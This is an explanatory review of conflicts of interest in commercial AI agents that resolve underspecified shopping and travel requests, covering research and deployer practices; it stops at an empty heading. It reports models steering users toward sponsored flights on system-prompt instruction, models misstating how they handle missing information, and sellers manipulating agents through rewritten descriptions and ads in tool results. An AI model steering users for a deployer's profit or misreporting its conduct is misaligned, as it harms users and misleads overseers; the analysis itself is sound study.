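# Conflicts of interest when commercial AI agents resolve ambiguous user requests

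## Ambiguous requests and who profits from how they are read

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions for a user, such as searching, comparing, filling in forms and paying. People usually give agents brief instructions in ordinary language. A request like "book me a flight to Mumbai next week" gives the destination and a rough date, but it leaves open how much the ticket may cost, which airlines are acceptable, which day and hour to leave, how many bags to pay for, whether the fare should be refundable and whether to add travel insurance. The agent has to settle all of this before it can buy a ticket, and the company that runs the agent may earn more from some choices than from others, for instance because one airline pays it a commission.

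Researchers have begun to measure how models handle this conflict of interest and whether human shoppers notice. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that 18 of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight more than half the time over a cheaper one, even though the sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much. Consumer law covers parts of the problem through rules on pre-set options and undisclosed paid recommendations. Legal scholars have proposed adding a duty of loyalty, the obligation of a lawyer or trustee to act in the client's interest.

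### What a request leaves open

A request is underspecified when, even with its context, it fits several different actions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) points out that the same words can be underspecified in one setting and clear in another. An agent that can read the traveller's calendar, for example, may know that she has a meeting in Mumbai on Tuesday morning, which settles her day of departure. The paper also separates underspecification from linguistic ambiguity, where a word or sentence has more than one meaning. The Mumbai request fits hundreds of bookings, though almost none of its words has two meanings ("next week", said on a Sunday, comes close). Everyday speech calls both things ambiguous, and a company can profit from either, so this section uses the two terms interchangeably.

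Whether an unclear request stops an agent depends on what information is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote out 48 computer tasks in full, then blurred or deleted one kind of information at a time: the goal, the context or the constraints. The agents' completion rate fell by 57 percentage points when the goal was unclear, but by only 2 when the constraints were unclear. Unclear constraints also lowered the share of runs that respected the constraints by 73 points, though this figure overstates the problem because the scoring held agents to restrictions that some versions of the task never stated. The pattern still matters for shopping because much of what the Mumbai traveller leaves out, such as a price ceiling or a wish to approve the purchase first, is a constraint, and an agent can finish the job without it.

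A reading of an underspecified request is a way of filling in the missing details that a reasonable person could accept. A nonstop economy flight on Tuesday morning with one checked bag is a reading of the Mumbai request, and so is a cheaper ticket on Thursday night with a change in Doha. A first-class suite is not a reading for most people, and a flight to Delhi is wrong. Lawyers have long dealt with the same problem in human assistants. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, imagine an assistant told to send a document overnight, for at most $100, to arrive by 10 a.m. One carrier charges $95 and the postal service charges $75. The assistant may reasonably choose the $95 carrier if the mail has been unreliable lately, because the law gives an agent implied authority to fill in what the instructions omit. Spending $150 would exceed that authority.

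A default is what happens if the user says nothing further. Suppose the agent replies that it will book the Tuesday flight with insurance unless the traveller objects. The insurance is a default, because she has to act to remove it. If the agent books immediately without showing her anything, its whole interpretation of the request becomes a default. This is common, since agents often fill gaps from learned habit without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found this behaviour in agents that write research reports.

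### The four parties

The user makes the request and pays for the ticket. The deployer is the company that offers the agent and chooses its instructions, tools and sources of revenue. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model and may also be the deployer. The seller, here an airline, provides what the user buys.

Most of the payments are ordinary. The user pays the airline for the seat and may pay the deployer a subscription, and a deployer that did not train its own model pays the developer to use one. The conflict of interest arises when the seller pays the deployer, either for promotion or for each completed sale. A sponsored item is an option whose seller pays in this way. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, the deployer earned commission on a few airlines' tickets and used the system prompt, the standing instructions that a user normally never sees, to ask the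 model to favour those airlines. The request was deliberately worded as a suggestion, so the model still had a choice.

The interest belongs to the deployer, since the agent itself earns nothing, and it reaches the user through software that appears to be working for her. Riedl and Desai argue that computer scientists have paid too little attention to this arrangement because their standard picture contains only an agent and the person who gives it a goal. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) goes further and argues that if a company's secret instructions can override the user's, the agent is, in the legal sense, the company's agent and not the user's.

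Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer and the deployer are different companies. A developer may have no stake in air fares and still have trained a model that readily follows a deployer's instructions about them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, suggests that each party should be responsible for what it controls, whether that is the training objectives or monitoring and revision. This rule seems sensible, but it assumes that outsiders can find out which company controlled what.

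### What counts as a conflict of interest

A party that chooses for someone else has a conflict of interest when it gains from a choice that may be worse for that person, even if it intends no harm and causes none. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written for medicine, defines a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest, such as income, will unduly influence judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's health. A doctor in those circumstances has a conflict whether or not income unduly influences her judgement, so saying that she has one implies nothing about her character.

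The deployer of a flight-booking agent has a conflict of interest as soon as it signs a commission agreement with an airline, even if that airline often has the best flight. Steering means moving a user toward an option because it benefits the deployer. Evidence of a commission is evidence of a conflict, but showing that the agent steers users requires further evidence.

According to Lange, a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she personally profits does wrong even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiary was entitled to a judgement free of that interest. Lange therefore treats acting under a conflict of interest as a breach in itself. Under the less strict medical definition, a conflict also exists even when the outcome is good, but it is a risk for institutions to manage.

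Several other things can leave a user with a bad purchase, and they call for different remedies.

Some agent failures are honest errors, which Riedl and Desai call the errant tool problem. Their examples include a shopping agent that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs and an airline chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The chatbot's mistake cost its own deployer money, which suggests that no hidden interest lay behind it. In a subtler error that She and colleagues describe, an agent with no bad intent acts on one plausible reading of an underspecified request when it should have asked. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, distinguishes the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" from the risk that a faithful one gets things wrong. An honest error stops being one if the deployer discovers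 it, notices that it makes money and leaves it alone.

Models also have biases that nobody paid to introduce. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed shopping agents a grid of eight products and shuffled their positions. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, and Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle ones. When one listing was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical rivals, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may choose better. A preference for the left-hand column benefits no one, at least until a deployer learns of it and puts its sponsored items there.

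Outside sellers can also manipulate an agent. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite product descriptions to appeal to the shopping agents, and in a quarter of the experiments a single rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases. Such manipulation harms users and any deployer that wants a neutral agent. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, note that paid promotion, a platform's favouring of its own products and outside manipulation can all look much the same in an agent's output, though the fitting responses are disclosure, antitrust enforcement and better security respectively. The deployer has a conflict of interest in the first two cases, even though no outside seller needs to pay it in the second.

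### Why gaps in a request hide the conflict

If the traveller says "under $500" and the agent spends $560, she can see the breach on her card statement. Riedl and Desai describe a case that a statement would not reveal. A user asks for an item under $500, and the agent finds it at $450 and at $425 but buys at $450 because its company has a deal with that seller. The agent has followed the instruction exactly, and the user may never learn of the lower offer. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats this imbalance as a basic problem of delegation, since agents are likely to have information that the people they act for do not.

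The problem in that example is easy to see because the item is the same at both prices, so anyone who saw the two offers side by side would object. Flights are seldom identical. The more expensive ticket might leave at a better hour or include a bag, and if the traveller questioned the choice, the agent could cite that difference, which might be the real reason. The National Academies make the same observation about medicine, where many decisions are close calls with plausible reasons on each side. An outsider usually cannot determine the motive behind such a decision, which is why conflict-of-interest policies focus on the circumstances instead of investigating each choice.

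Even a complete transcript may not show whether an agent's choice suited the user. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, constructed an example with two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is better on another quality, and battery life is equal. The agent asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. Two simulated users both truthfully answer "comfort", and the agent picks B for both. The first user cares most about comfort, and for them B scores 0.80 on Li's scale of benefit, against 0.53 for A. The second cares most about the quality the agent never asked about, and for them B scores 0.53, against 0.76 for A. The products, question, answer and purchase are the same in both conversations, so an auditor with the full transcript could not tell which user got the right headphones.

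Li invented the users and their preferences. In the accompanying experiment, a mild instruction to keep the sponsor in mind changed no purchases; only an explicit order to ask one-sided questions did. The example proves that a transcript can be uninformative, but it doesn't show how often real transcripts are.

Conflicts of this kind are much older than AI. A salesperson on commission has one, but the customer generally knows who employs the salesperson and can look at the other products on the shelf. Lange also argues that a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, while an assistant trained to keep users engaged has the company's interest mixed into its training target. An interest that enters through training is therefore harder to remove than a commission written into the system prompt, which the deployer can delete.

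A ranked page of search results is a closer comparison. Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026), in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, treat product search as a conflict over how to interpret a query, because a shopping site that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when people buy more expensive products. When they searched a well-known site for "headset", the top results cost between $24.99 and $39.95. Sorting by price brought up a charging cord, then earbuds, microphones and cables, and headphones did not outnumber accessories until the seventh page. A price cap of $19 worked better, although the second result still cost $21. The site was not very helpful, but the shopper could see what it was doing and respond by sorting or setting a price cap.

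Their paper also contains a simple model of when pushing back works. A site has two headphones, one at $25.20 and one at $39.99 with a slightly higher rating. It earns an extra commission *c* if it ranks the more expensive one first, and it loses *L* if the user is dissatisfied with the ranking. When the user wants a bargain, the site gets *c* − *L* from putting the more expensive headphone first and nothing from putting the cheaper one first. The site therefore does best to follow the query if *c* is smaller than *L*. Otherwise, it has no reason to put the cheaper headphone first, whatever the user asks for.

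Aryal and colleagues wrote about search pages, but the same calculation suggests that an agent could be worse. The loss *L* depends on users finding out that they could have done better, and on a results page they can find the cheaper headphone by scrolling down. When an agent receives the results, the user may never see them, as *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) notes. A traveller who gets one confirmed ticket to Mumbai at a tolerable price has little reason to be dissatisfied unless she checks the other fares herself. If she doesn't, *L* is small, and a small commission is enough to outweigh it.

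## How agents fill gaps and when they ask

Agents have to fill gaps in requests whether or not a seller pays their deployer. Their behavior when no seller pays is the baseline for judging steering. It also determines how much room there is to steer, since an agent has nothing to decide about a detail the user has already settled.

### From request to action

An agent starts with the request and whatever context it can access, such as earlier messages, saved preferences, a calendar and the system prompt. It uses these to guess what the user left out. If the Mumbai traveller flew economy on her last three trips, economy is a good guess for this one. If the agent has no information about her, its guess comes from training and so reflects what travellers generally want.

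The agent can then ask a clarifying question to learn which reading the user wants before acting, state an assumption and proceed ("I'm assuming you want one checked bag"), or proceed silently. Wen and colleagues sort the behaviour of research agents in this way, into "ask", "assume" and "unaware", where an unaware agent shows no sign of having noticed the gap. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also allows for some mixed cases. An agent may ask a question and, in the same message, deliver work that depends on the answer, or it may silently leave out the part of the task that needed the missing fact.

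A stated assumption helps the user most if she reads it before the agent pays. If she first learns about the checked bag from the receipt, she has to cancel it or keep it.

### When a question is worth asking

Under a standard rule from decision theory, an agent should ask when the expected gain from knowing the answer outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the rule to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turned it into a procedure for agents built on language models.

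Let θ stand for what the user wants, *b*(θ) for the probability that the agent gives to each possibility, and *U*(θ, *a*) for how well an action *a* serves a user who wants θ. If the agent acts at once, the best result it can expect is

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of Σ *b*(θ) *U*(θ, *a*)

Suppose it first asks a question *q*. Each possible answer *y* would change its probabilities to some new set *b*ᵧ, and might change which action is best. The value of the question is the average result after hearing the answer, minus the result of acting now:

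VoI(*q*) = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

If the interruption lowers utility by *c*, the agent should ask question *q* when VoI(*q*) − *c* is greater than zero. When several questions pass this test, it asks the one with the largest difference, updates its probabilities and checks again. It acts once no question passes.

Suppose the agent is 70% confident that the Mumbai traveller wants the nonstop flight on Tuesday and 30% that she wants the cheaper one on Thursday, and that getting the right ticket is worth $80 more to her than getting the wrong one. Booking Tuesday without asking has an expected loss of 0.3 × $80, or $24. A truthful answer would remove that loss, so the question is worth $24, and the agent should ask if she values not being interrupted at less than that, say $5. If her past bookings raise the agent's confidence to 95%, the question is worth only $4 and the agent should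 book.

Many agents use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level, regardless of how much a mistake would matter. Dong and colleagues compared this rule with their own procedure on a pair of guessing tasks, in which naming the right animal earned 1 point and making the right medical diagnosis earned 10. With a small penalty for each question, their procedure scored 14.14 and the best-tuned confidence threshold scored 11.49. The procedure matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across the guessing tasks, a flight-choice task and an online shop.

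The procedure depends on accurate inputs, and the model produces most of them itself by estimating the probabilities and simulating the user's likely replies. An overconfident model will calculate a low value for its questions and will seldom ask them. The designer has to choose *c*. The rule also assumes that *U* measures benefit to the user and excludes the deployer's earnings.

### What agents do in practice

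Wen and colleagues studied agents that search the web and write long reports. To see what people leave out of their queries, they collected 176 cases in which researchers had rewritten a query after an unsatisfactory answer. The usual omissions were the scope of the question, precise technical terms and preferences about the answer. They then removed these kinds of information from queries in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents. On the largest benchmark, with all three kinds removed, the agents responded as follows.

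| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |

On another benchmark, the agents stated assumptions more often, in up to 51% of runs, but still rarely asked questions. This may partly reflect the type of product. The public version of DR Tulu, for instance, does not accept follow-up messages, so a user could not answer its questions.

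The gaps lowered the reports' scores for meeting the user's original need by 26% to 65%. A reader could easily miss this, because the citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before. One query concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers deleted the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about patients who cough up blood from the lungs, and its score halved. The agents' search terms also came less from the user's words and more from what the models had learned in training.

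In three of the four conditions, reports lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents noticed mainly the gaps that were hardest to fill by guessing, in which case asking would have been better. The result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm, and the scores could not measure its main benefit, which is that the user can spot and correct a wrong assumption.

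The usual gap in a shopping request is a missing constraint, which is also the kind of gap agents seem least likely to ask about. Huang and colleagues ran their computer tasks 20,160 times, using five models in each of four harnesses (the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tools). When they deleted the constraints entirely, agents completed about as many tasks as before, but none of the completed runs met all the original constraints, which the agents had not seen but could have asked about. The agents tended to ask when they could not continue. Huang and colleagues estimated that giving agents full information whenever they asked would have raised success by 24 percentage points where the goal was missing, but by only 3 where the constraints were missing.

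Song and colleagues tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 18 models 86 everyday tasks, three times each, with a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The larger GPT and Claude models usually stated their assumptions, while Qwen's and Google's models often filled in missing information without asking or saying so. In one of the paper's examples, a user without a car books accommodation around an agent's travel plan, then discovers that the plan requires driving.

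Models' own accounts of this behaviour are unreliable. When Song and colleagues asked 14 of the models how they typically handle missing information, the models said in 62% of replies that they proceed and flag their assumptions, but they did this in only about 36% of the relevant cases. In 91% of replies, they said they ask questions both before and after delivering a first answer, but the observed figure was 16%. Deployers and regulators who want to know how an agent fills gaps therefore need to observe its behaviour.

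How often agents ask also varies widely with the model and the task. For *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made 285 incomplete versions of long workplace, coding and tool-use tasks by deleting one or two details, and let agents question a simulated user. GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs on the tool-use tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked on the coding tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of tool-use runs and 11% of coding runs. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The answers helped on the tool-use tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all of the originals, but 47% of the incomplete versions when it could not ask and 78% when it could.

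Pu and colleagues found that vague phrases such as "the file" or "an appropriate color" often led agents to make confident but wrong assumptions, whereas deleting the detail altogether could make the gap easier to notice. Asking for "a reasonable fare" may therefore be riskier than not mentioning price.

### Preferences that form while choosing

In these experiments the researchers had decided beforehand what the user wanted, so a right answer existed even when nobody was there to supply it. Real shoppers often don't know enough to have a preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, give the example of a first-time buyer of hiking boots. She can name a size and a budget but has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread), which affects what terrain is safe, so asking her what lug depth she prefers will achieve nothing.

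They borrow a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. A buyer already has a view on "search" features, such as price, so asking is enough. For "experience" features, she needs to see examples before she knows what she likes. "Credence" features, such as the difference between two similar fabrics, require an explanation first. In a small study, 25 people imagined shopping for a sweater and considered ten features each. All of them asked for examples or an explanation at least once. They could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. People differed in which features they needed help with.

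Saracay and colleagues then built COSHOP, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items, from which the shopper picks one. Each shopper represents a real person in an existing dataset, and the right answer is an item that person bought or rated highly. The shopper starts with only a few preferences and gains more only when the agent does the appropriate thing, whether that is asking, showing or explaining.

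Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given the shopper's full list of preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them through conversation. In conversation, no model exceeded 56% on any of the three catalogues, and none drew out more than 54% of the shoppers' preferences. The models asked many questions but rarely explained anything, and their descriptions of examples often repeated what the shopper had already mentioned. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions only asked the shopper to confirm something she had clearly stated.

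In a variation on this test, Saracay and colleagues gave the simulated shoppers full descriptions of the five items and a full set of preferences, and the shoppers chose better than the agents had. A traveller who sees three well-described fares may therefore do better than one whose agent picks a fare for her, even if the agent is good at searching.

COSHOP has to simplify to produce a score. Its shoppers start with a target, and a preference never changes once it appears. But according to the older decision-making research that Saracay and colleagues draw on, people construct preferences as they choose, partly from what they encounter. Suppose one agent shows the Mumbai traveller three refundable fares and explains how often plans change, and another shows her three cheap fares. She might sincerely prefer flexibility after the first conversation and a low price after the second.

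In a case like this, the user has no fixed preference for the agent to discover. Under the decision rule, θ is assumed to exist before the agent asks about it, but here the conversation helps to create it. What the agent shows the traveller doesn't change her bank balance or the fact that her meeting is on Tuesday. But where she has no settled view, nobody can measure steering as the distance between what she bought and what she truly wanted. It may be more practical to check whether the agent chose its examples and explanations for her benefit.

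### The case against constant questions

Pu and colleagues list three problems with making agents ask about everything. Each question breaks the user's concentration, the work stops until she replies, and too many questions make her trust the agent less. A traveller who has to answer a dozen questions about seats, meals and baggage may save little effort by having an agent book her flight.

Most missing details don't matter. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The second question is probably a waste of time, unless the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

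Some agents ask unnecessary questions and still fail to get details they need from the user. On *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, the best agent obtained 44.3% of the details that only the user could provide. Between 23% and 40% of the questions agents asked were unnecessary because the answer was already in the user's history or did not affect the task.

Asking better questions seems to help agents more than asking additional ones. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small model interject with questions while an agent handled retail and airline requests. Before training, the model interjected about four times per task, and the agent's success rate slipped from 15.4% to 14.9%. After the researchers trained it with a reward for questions whose answers made the user's true goal more probable,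 it interjected 1.3 times per task, and success rose to 17.8%. These differences are small and the success rates are low, but Pranav M R and colleagues found a much larger effect. With a patient simulated user and the same number of questions, training increased the share of missing details their assistant recovered, from 28% to 78%. In a preregistered study with 76 people, the trained assistant also produced images closer to what users were trying to match, while asking fewer questions and taking less of their time.

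Even a perfectly loyal agent that followed the decision rule would guess many details without asking, because asking about them would burden the user more than it helped her.

### Who chooses when the agent does not ask

When an agent proceeds without asking, the choice is in practice made by whoever shaped its guess. The developer has some of this influence. Song and colleagues instructed two of Google's Gemma models to adopt whichever way of handling missing information each used least. The larger model's use of that approach rose from 2% to 12% of cases, and the smaller model's did not change. Training the smaller model on transcripts from Claude Opus 5 barely moved its overall habits toward Claude's. A deployer that rents a model may therefore find it hard to change how the model handles missing information.

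Deployers can still strongly affect how often an agent asks. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the same five models asked questions in about 27% of incomplete tasks under one harness and in 9% to 11% under the other three. Pu and colleagues got a similar effect from a short addition to the system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 241 questions over 300 runs when the addition described the user as available to answer questions, but 124 when it described a very busy user who should be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. The answers also helped less in the busy-user condition, adding 17 points to the agent's score for partial progress instead of 24.

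Neither instruction specified what the agent should assume, but the second shifted more decisions from the user to the agent. A preference for a cheap ticket would rarely count as a "factual failure", so an agent under the second instruction would probably guess the traveller's budget. She couldn't know that a different instruction in the system prompt would have led it to ask.

This leaves a deployer with considerable discretion, even without overriding anything the user said. It can set a high penalty for interrupting the user, with good reason, since people dislike being pestered. The agent will then make more of the purchase decisions itself, and many of those choices will stand because people tend to keep the defaults they are given.

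## How the deployer's revenue can enter the choice

A deployer can take money from sellers without letting it affect what the agent recommends. OpenAI says that ads in its assistant, ChatGPT, work this way. In other arrangements, the seller's money can more easily influence the agent's choice, and in some of them the user would see no sign of it.

### Ads beside the answer

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026 to adults in the United States on its Free and low-cost Go plans, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads are labeled and appear below the response. By the end of August, they were generating revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the totals at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. About 1.2 billion people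 use ChatGPT each week, though subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains to advertisers that they compete for ad space in an auction. The system weighs each bid by the ad's relevance to the conversation. The auction is second-price, so the winner's price depends on the runner-up's bid. Advertisers can pay for views or for clicks, and OpenAI suggests a starting maximum of $3 to $5 per click. Some campaigns aim at purchases but can still be billed by the click, so OpenAI often earns the same whether or not the user buys.

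OpenAI says the ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. An audit cited in *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) found that the ads appear below the response, separate from its text. But an ad's position doesn't show what the answer would have been if OpenAI sold no ads. A user who is told exactly which headphones to buy has less reason to click on a headphone ad, so OpenAI could gain from a less decisive answer. This gives OpenAI a conflict of interest, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI steers the answers.

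Some companies place ads closer to the answer. Qiu and Mei note that in some markets Google's ads can appear inside AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results.

### Six routes into the choice

The deployer's revenue can also affect the choice itself. In the table, "possible" means that a deployer has the technical means, whether or not any company uses them.

| Route | What the deployer changes | What the user sees | Status in late 2026 |
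|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | The recommendation, without the instruction behind it | Shown in experiments; possible in products |
| Catalogue and search tool | Which options reach the model, and in what order | The options that got through, or only the winner | Sponsored placement documented; hidden ranking by profit possible |
| Connected tools | Which outside services the agent can call | Whatever the model passes on | Ads in tool results documented |
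| Training | The model's habits | Ordinary-looking advice | Possible |
| Preset values | Payment, delivery, extras, renewal | A completed order form, or a receipt | Preset payment and repeat orders documented; preset paid extras possible |
| Questions | Whether the agent asks, and about what | The questions it asks | Paid conversation openers documented; withholding questions for profit possible |

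The system prompt is the easiest way for a deployer's revenue to influence the choice. A deployer can add a sentence favouring an airline and remove it the same day. Most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested followed such an instruction, and *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) set out to reproduce their result. The instruction is at least written down, so an investigator who can demand documents could read it.

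### What the model gets to choose from

An agent can only choose among the options it receives. Suppose a search tool finds 40 pairs of headphones and passes five to the model, and four of the five pay the deployer a commission. Even an unbiased model will probably recommend one that pays a commission. Its system prompt contains nothing suspicious, and its explanation may be honest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* that position in the ranking may matter more with assistants than with ordinary lists, because an assistant may show only one or two options.

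Amazon sells placement among the options. In May 2026 it merged its shopping assistant, Rufus, with Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant, to make Alexa for Shopping. The agent answers questions in Amazon's search bar, compares products, fills carts and can make some purchases. It reached Canada in November (MobileSyrup, *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada*, 2026). That month Amazon began inviting some US customers to shop by text message (Tate, *You'll soon be able to text Alexa to shop on Amazon*, 2026).

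Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) tells advertisers that their existing sponsored campaigns are automatically eligible to appear in Alexa for Shopping. In its example from Alexa+, a customer says "show me mirrorless cameras", a sponsored camera appears in the results, and she can tell Alexa to put it in her cart. The ad is therefore one of the options she chooses between. Amazon had earlier told advertisers that Rufus might write its own text to go with their ads, based on the conversation, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI personal shopper is sharing ads with its advice*. An ad in ChatGPT, by contrast, uses the advertiser's copy.

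It is harder to find out whether revenue also affects the choice of products that carry no sponsored label. Genasci Smith, Wu and King wrote in *Designing Loyalty* (August 2026) that Amazon does not tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against alternatives, or whether profit margins and advertising relationships count.

Amazon's Shop Direct feature lists products that Amazon does not sell, and for some of them a "Buy for Me" button lets Amazon's agent place the order on the merchant's website. Amazon said in 2026 that Shop Direct covered over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, with tens of millions available through Buy for Me. Amazon had listed some merchants without their asking. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2026) describes a shop owner who discovered the programme when she began receiving strange orders, many for products she no longer sold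 or had run out of.

Amazon took no commission on these outside sales when EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales* appeared, and it would not discuss its future plans. When an agent earns its deployer money on inside sales but not on outside ones, the deployer has a reason to favour the inside ones, and anyone looking only for commissions would miss this. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that Amazon benefits from keeping shoppers in its app and from collecting data on what they buy elsewhere.

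### Ads inside connected tools

Agents often get information from outside services, such as a price-comparison site or a hotel database. Many connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing tools to a model and returning their results. Whoever runs an MCP server can include paid placements in those results. The model processes the results first and selects what to show the user.

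Pouryousef and colleagues looked for such ads in November 2026. They contacted 332,130 server addresses, of which 101,363 answered without a login, and sent harmless test queries to their read-only tools. They found evidence of advertising on 579 of these servers (0.57%), and 226 returned ads when queried. Among 122,656 software packages that users can run locally, only 52 served ads. So the practice is rare, though they identified 173 advertising networks that sell to agents or chat applications.

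On about half of the 226 servers, the operators had inserted the ads themselves. Pouryousef and colleagues found operators inserting affiliate links on 97 servers and sponsored items on 9. Affiliate links pay the operator a commission if someone buys after following them. An operator can attach one to a result that would have appeared anyway, in which case the payment doesn't affect the choice. Sponsored items, which the operator adds to the list because a seller pays, can change both which items the model receives and their order.

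The agent could see little of this. Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42.2% had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, such as the advertiser's name or the reason for showing the ad. About 65% of the links hid their destination, so an agent would have to open one to learn which shop it was recommending.

The ads also depended on the query's wording. When the researchers repeated a query, the two sets of ads overlapped by 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept the subject and changed only the intent, for example by asking to "buy" the product online, the overlap fell by 0.40. The agent usually writes these queries itself. A user who asks for good travel headphones may not know that her agent added "buy" to the search, or that this changed which paid links came back.

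The money in this case usually goes to whoever runs the tool. The deployer gains only if it runs the tool itself, shares the income or picks tools that pay it. A deployer with no stake in a sale can still pass on somebody else's conflict of interest. Amazon has a similar arrangement for outside developers on Alexa. Its *Recommend Products with Alexa Shopping Kit* gives the example of a role-playing game that suggests buying the matching board game, for which the role-playing game's maker can earn a commission.

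The MCP figures are a lower bound because nearly 160,000 of the addresses required credentials, and the researchers could not see what those servers return. They also could not confirm that anyone was paid for a particular ad, and they did not track whether the ads reached users. They recommend attaching a machine-readable notice to each paid item, so that the user's software could display the notice regardless of what the model wrote.

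### Training on sales

A company could also reward a model during training for conversations that end in a purchase, or for keeping people in the app. The model would learn to favor options that lead to those outcomes without being instructed to, and someone who read the system prompt and every search result would see no sign of the bias.

A deployer could train its agent on sales, but this is only a possibility. In late 2025 Amazon credited its assistant, Rufus, with an estimated $10 billion in extra annualised sales, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. That shows Amazon measures the assistant's sales. It doesn't show that Amazon trains Rufus on them, since a good assistant would raise sales anyway.

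Training is easier for a deployer that owns its model. Before it renamed Rufus, Amazon said the assistant drew on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova models and a custom-built model. Amazon has more freedom to train the last two. A deployer that rents all its models can still get some of the effect of training by trial and error. If it tests ten versions of its system prompt and keeps the one that brings in the most revenue, it may select for steering that none of its staff intended or noticed.

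### Presets and questions

Agents that can pay need preset values. According to Amazon, a customer can tell Alexa for Shopping to buy a pair of headphones when they are 30% off, and it will do so with her default payment method. Buy for Me fills in her main address and card and asks her to confirm the order. The Scheduled Actions feature can add "healthy kids' snacks" to her cart every month.

Many different brands would satisfy the snacks request. Amazon reduces the risk of a poor choice by leaving checkout to the customer, and its agent pays without her only after she has named the product and the price. This division is sensible, though the full cart is still a default that she may accept without changing. The agent can also make a default easier to escape, since a customer can skip a subscription delivery or change its frequency just by asking.

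The presets that Amazon describes for payment, address and repetition save the customer time, even if they also help Amazon sell more. A deployer could use the same kind of preset to add travel insurance, faster delivery or a plan that renews monthly, but a paid extra serves the customer only if she would have wanted it.

Sellers can already pay Amazon to invite shoppers to chat with Alexa about their products. These sponsored prompts appear in search results and on product pages, and tapping one opens the chat. Amazon tells advertisers that nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with a prompt go on talking about that brand, and that adding prompts to one type of ad raises conversions by 6%. These figures come from the company selling the ads, but they suggest why a brand would want to choose the topic of conversation.

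Amazon's *agentic ads*, introduced in June 2026 on its Echo Show devices, take customers from the ad through to the purchase. In an example from Amazon's *Order a pizza or buy concert tickets* (2026), a customer sees an ad for the Papa Johns pizza chain and starts an order. Drawing on past conversations about her favourite toppings, Alexa asks if she wants a large pepperoni. The question is helpful if she has settled on Papa Johns, but it doesn't help her decide between Papa Johns and the pizzeria down the road, and nothing in the format prompts Alexa to raise that choice.

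In both formats the customer can tell that a seller is involved. An ordinary agent that skips a clarifying question because the answer might cost its deployer money would be much harder to catch. There is no documented case of this, but a simple calculation shows when skipping the question would be profitable for the deployer.

### A worked example

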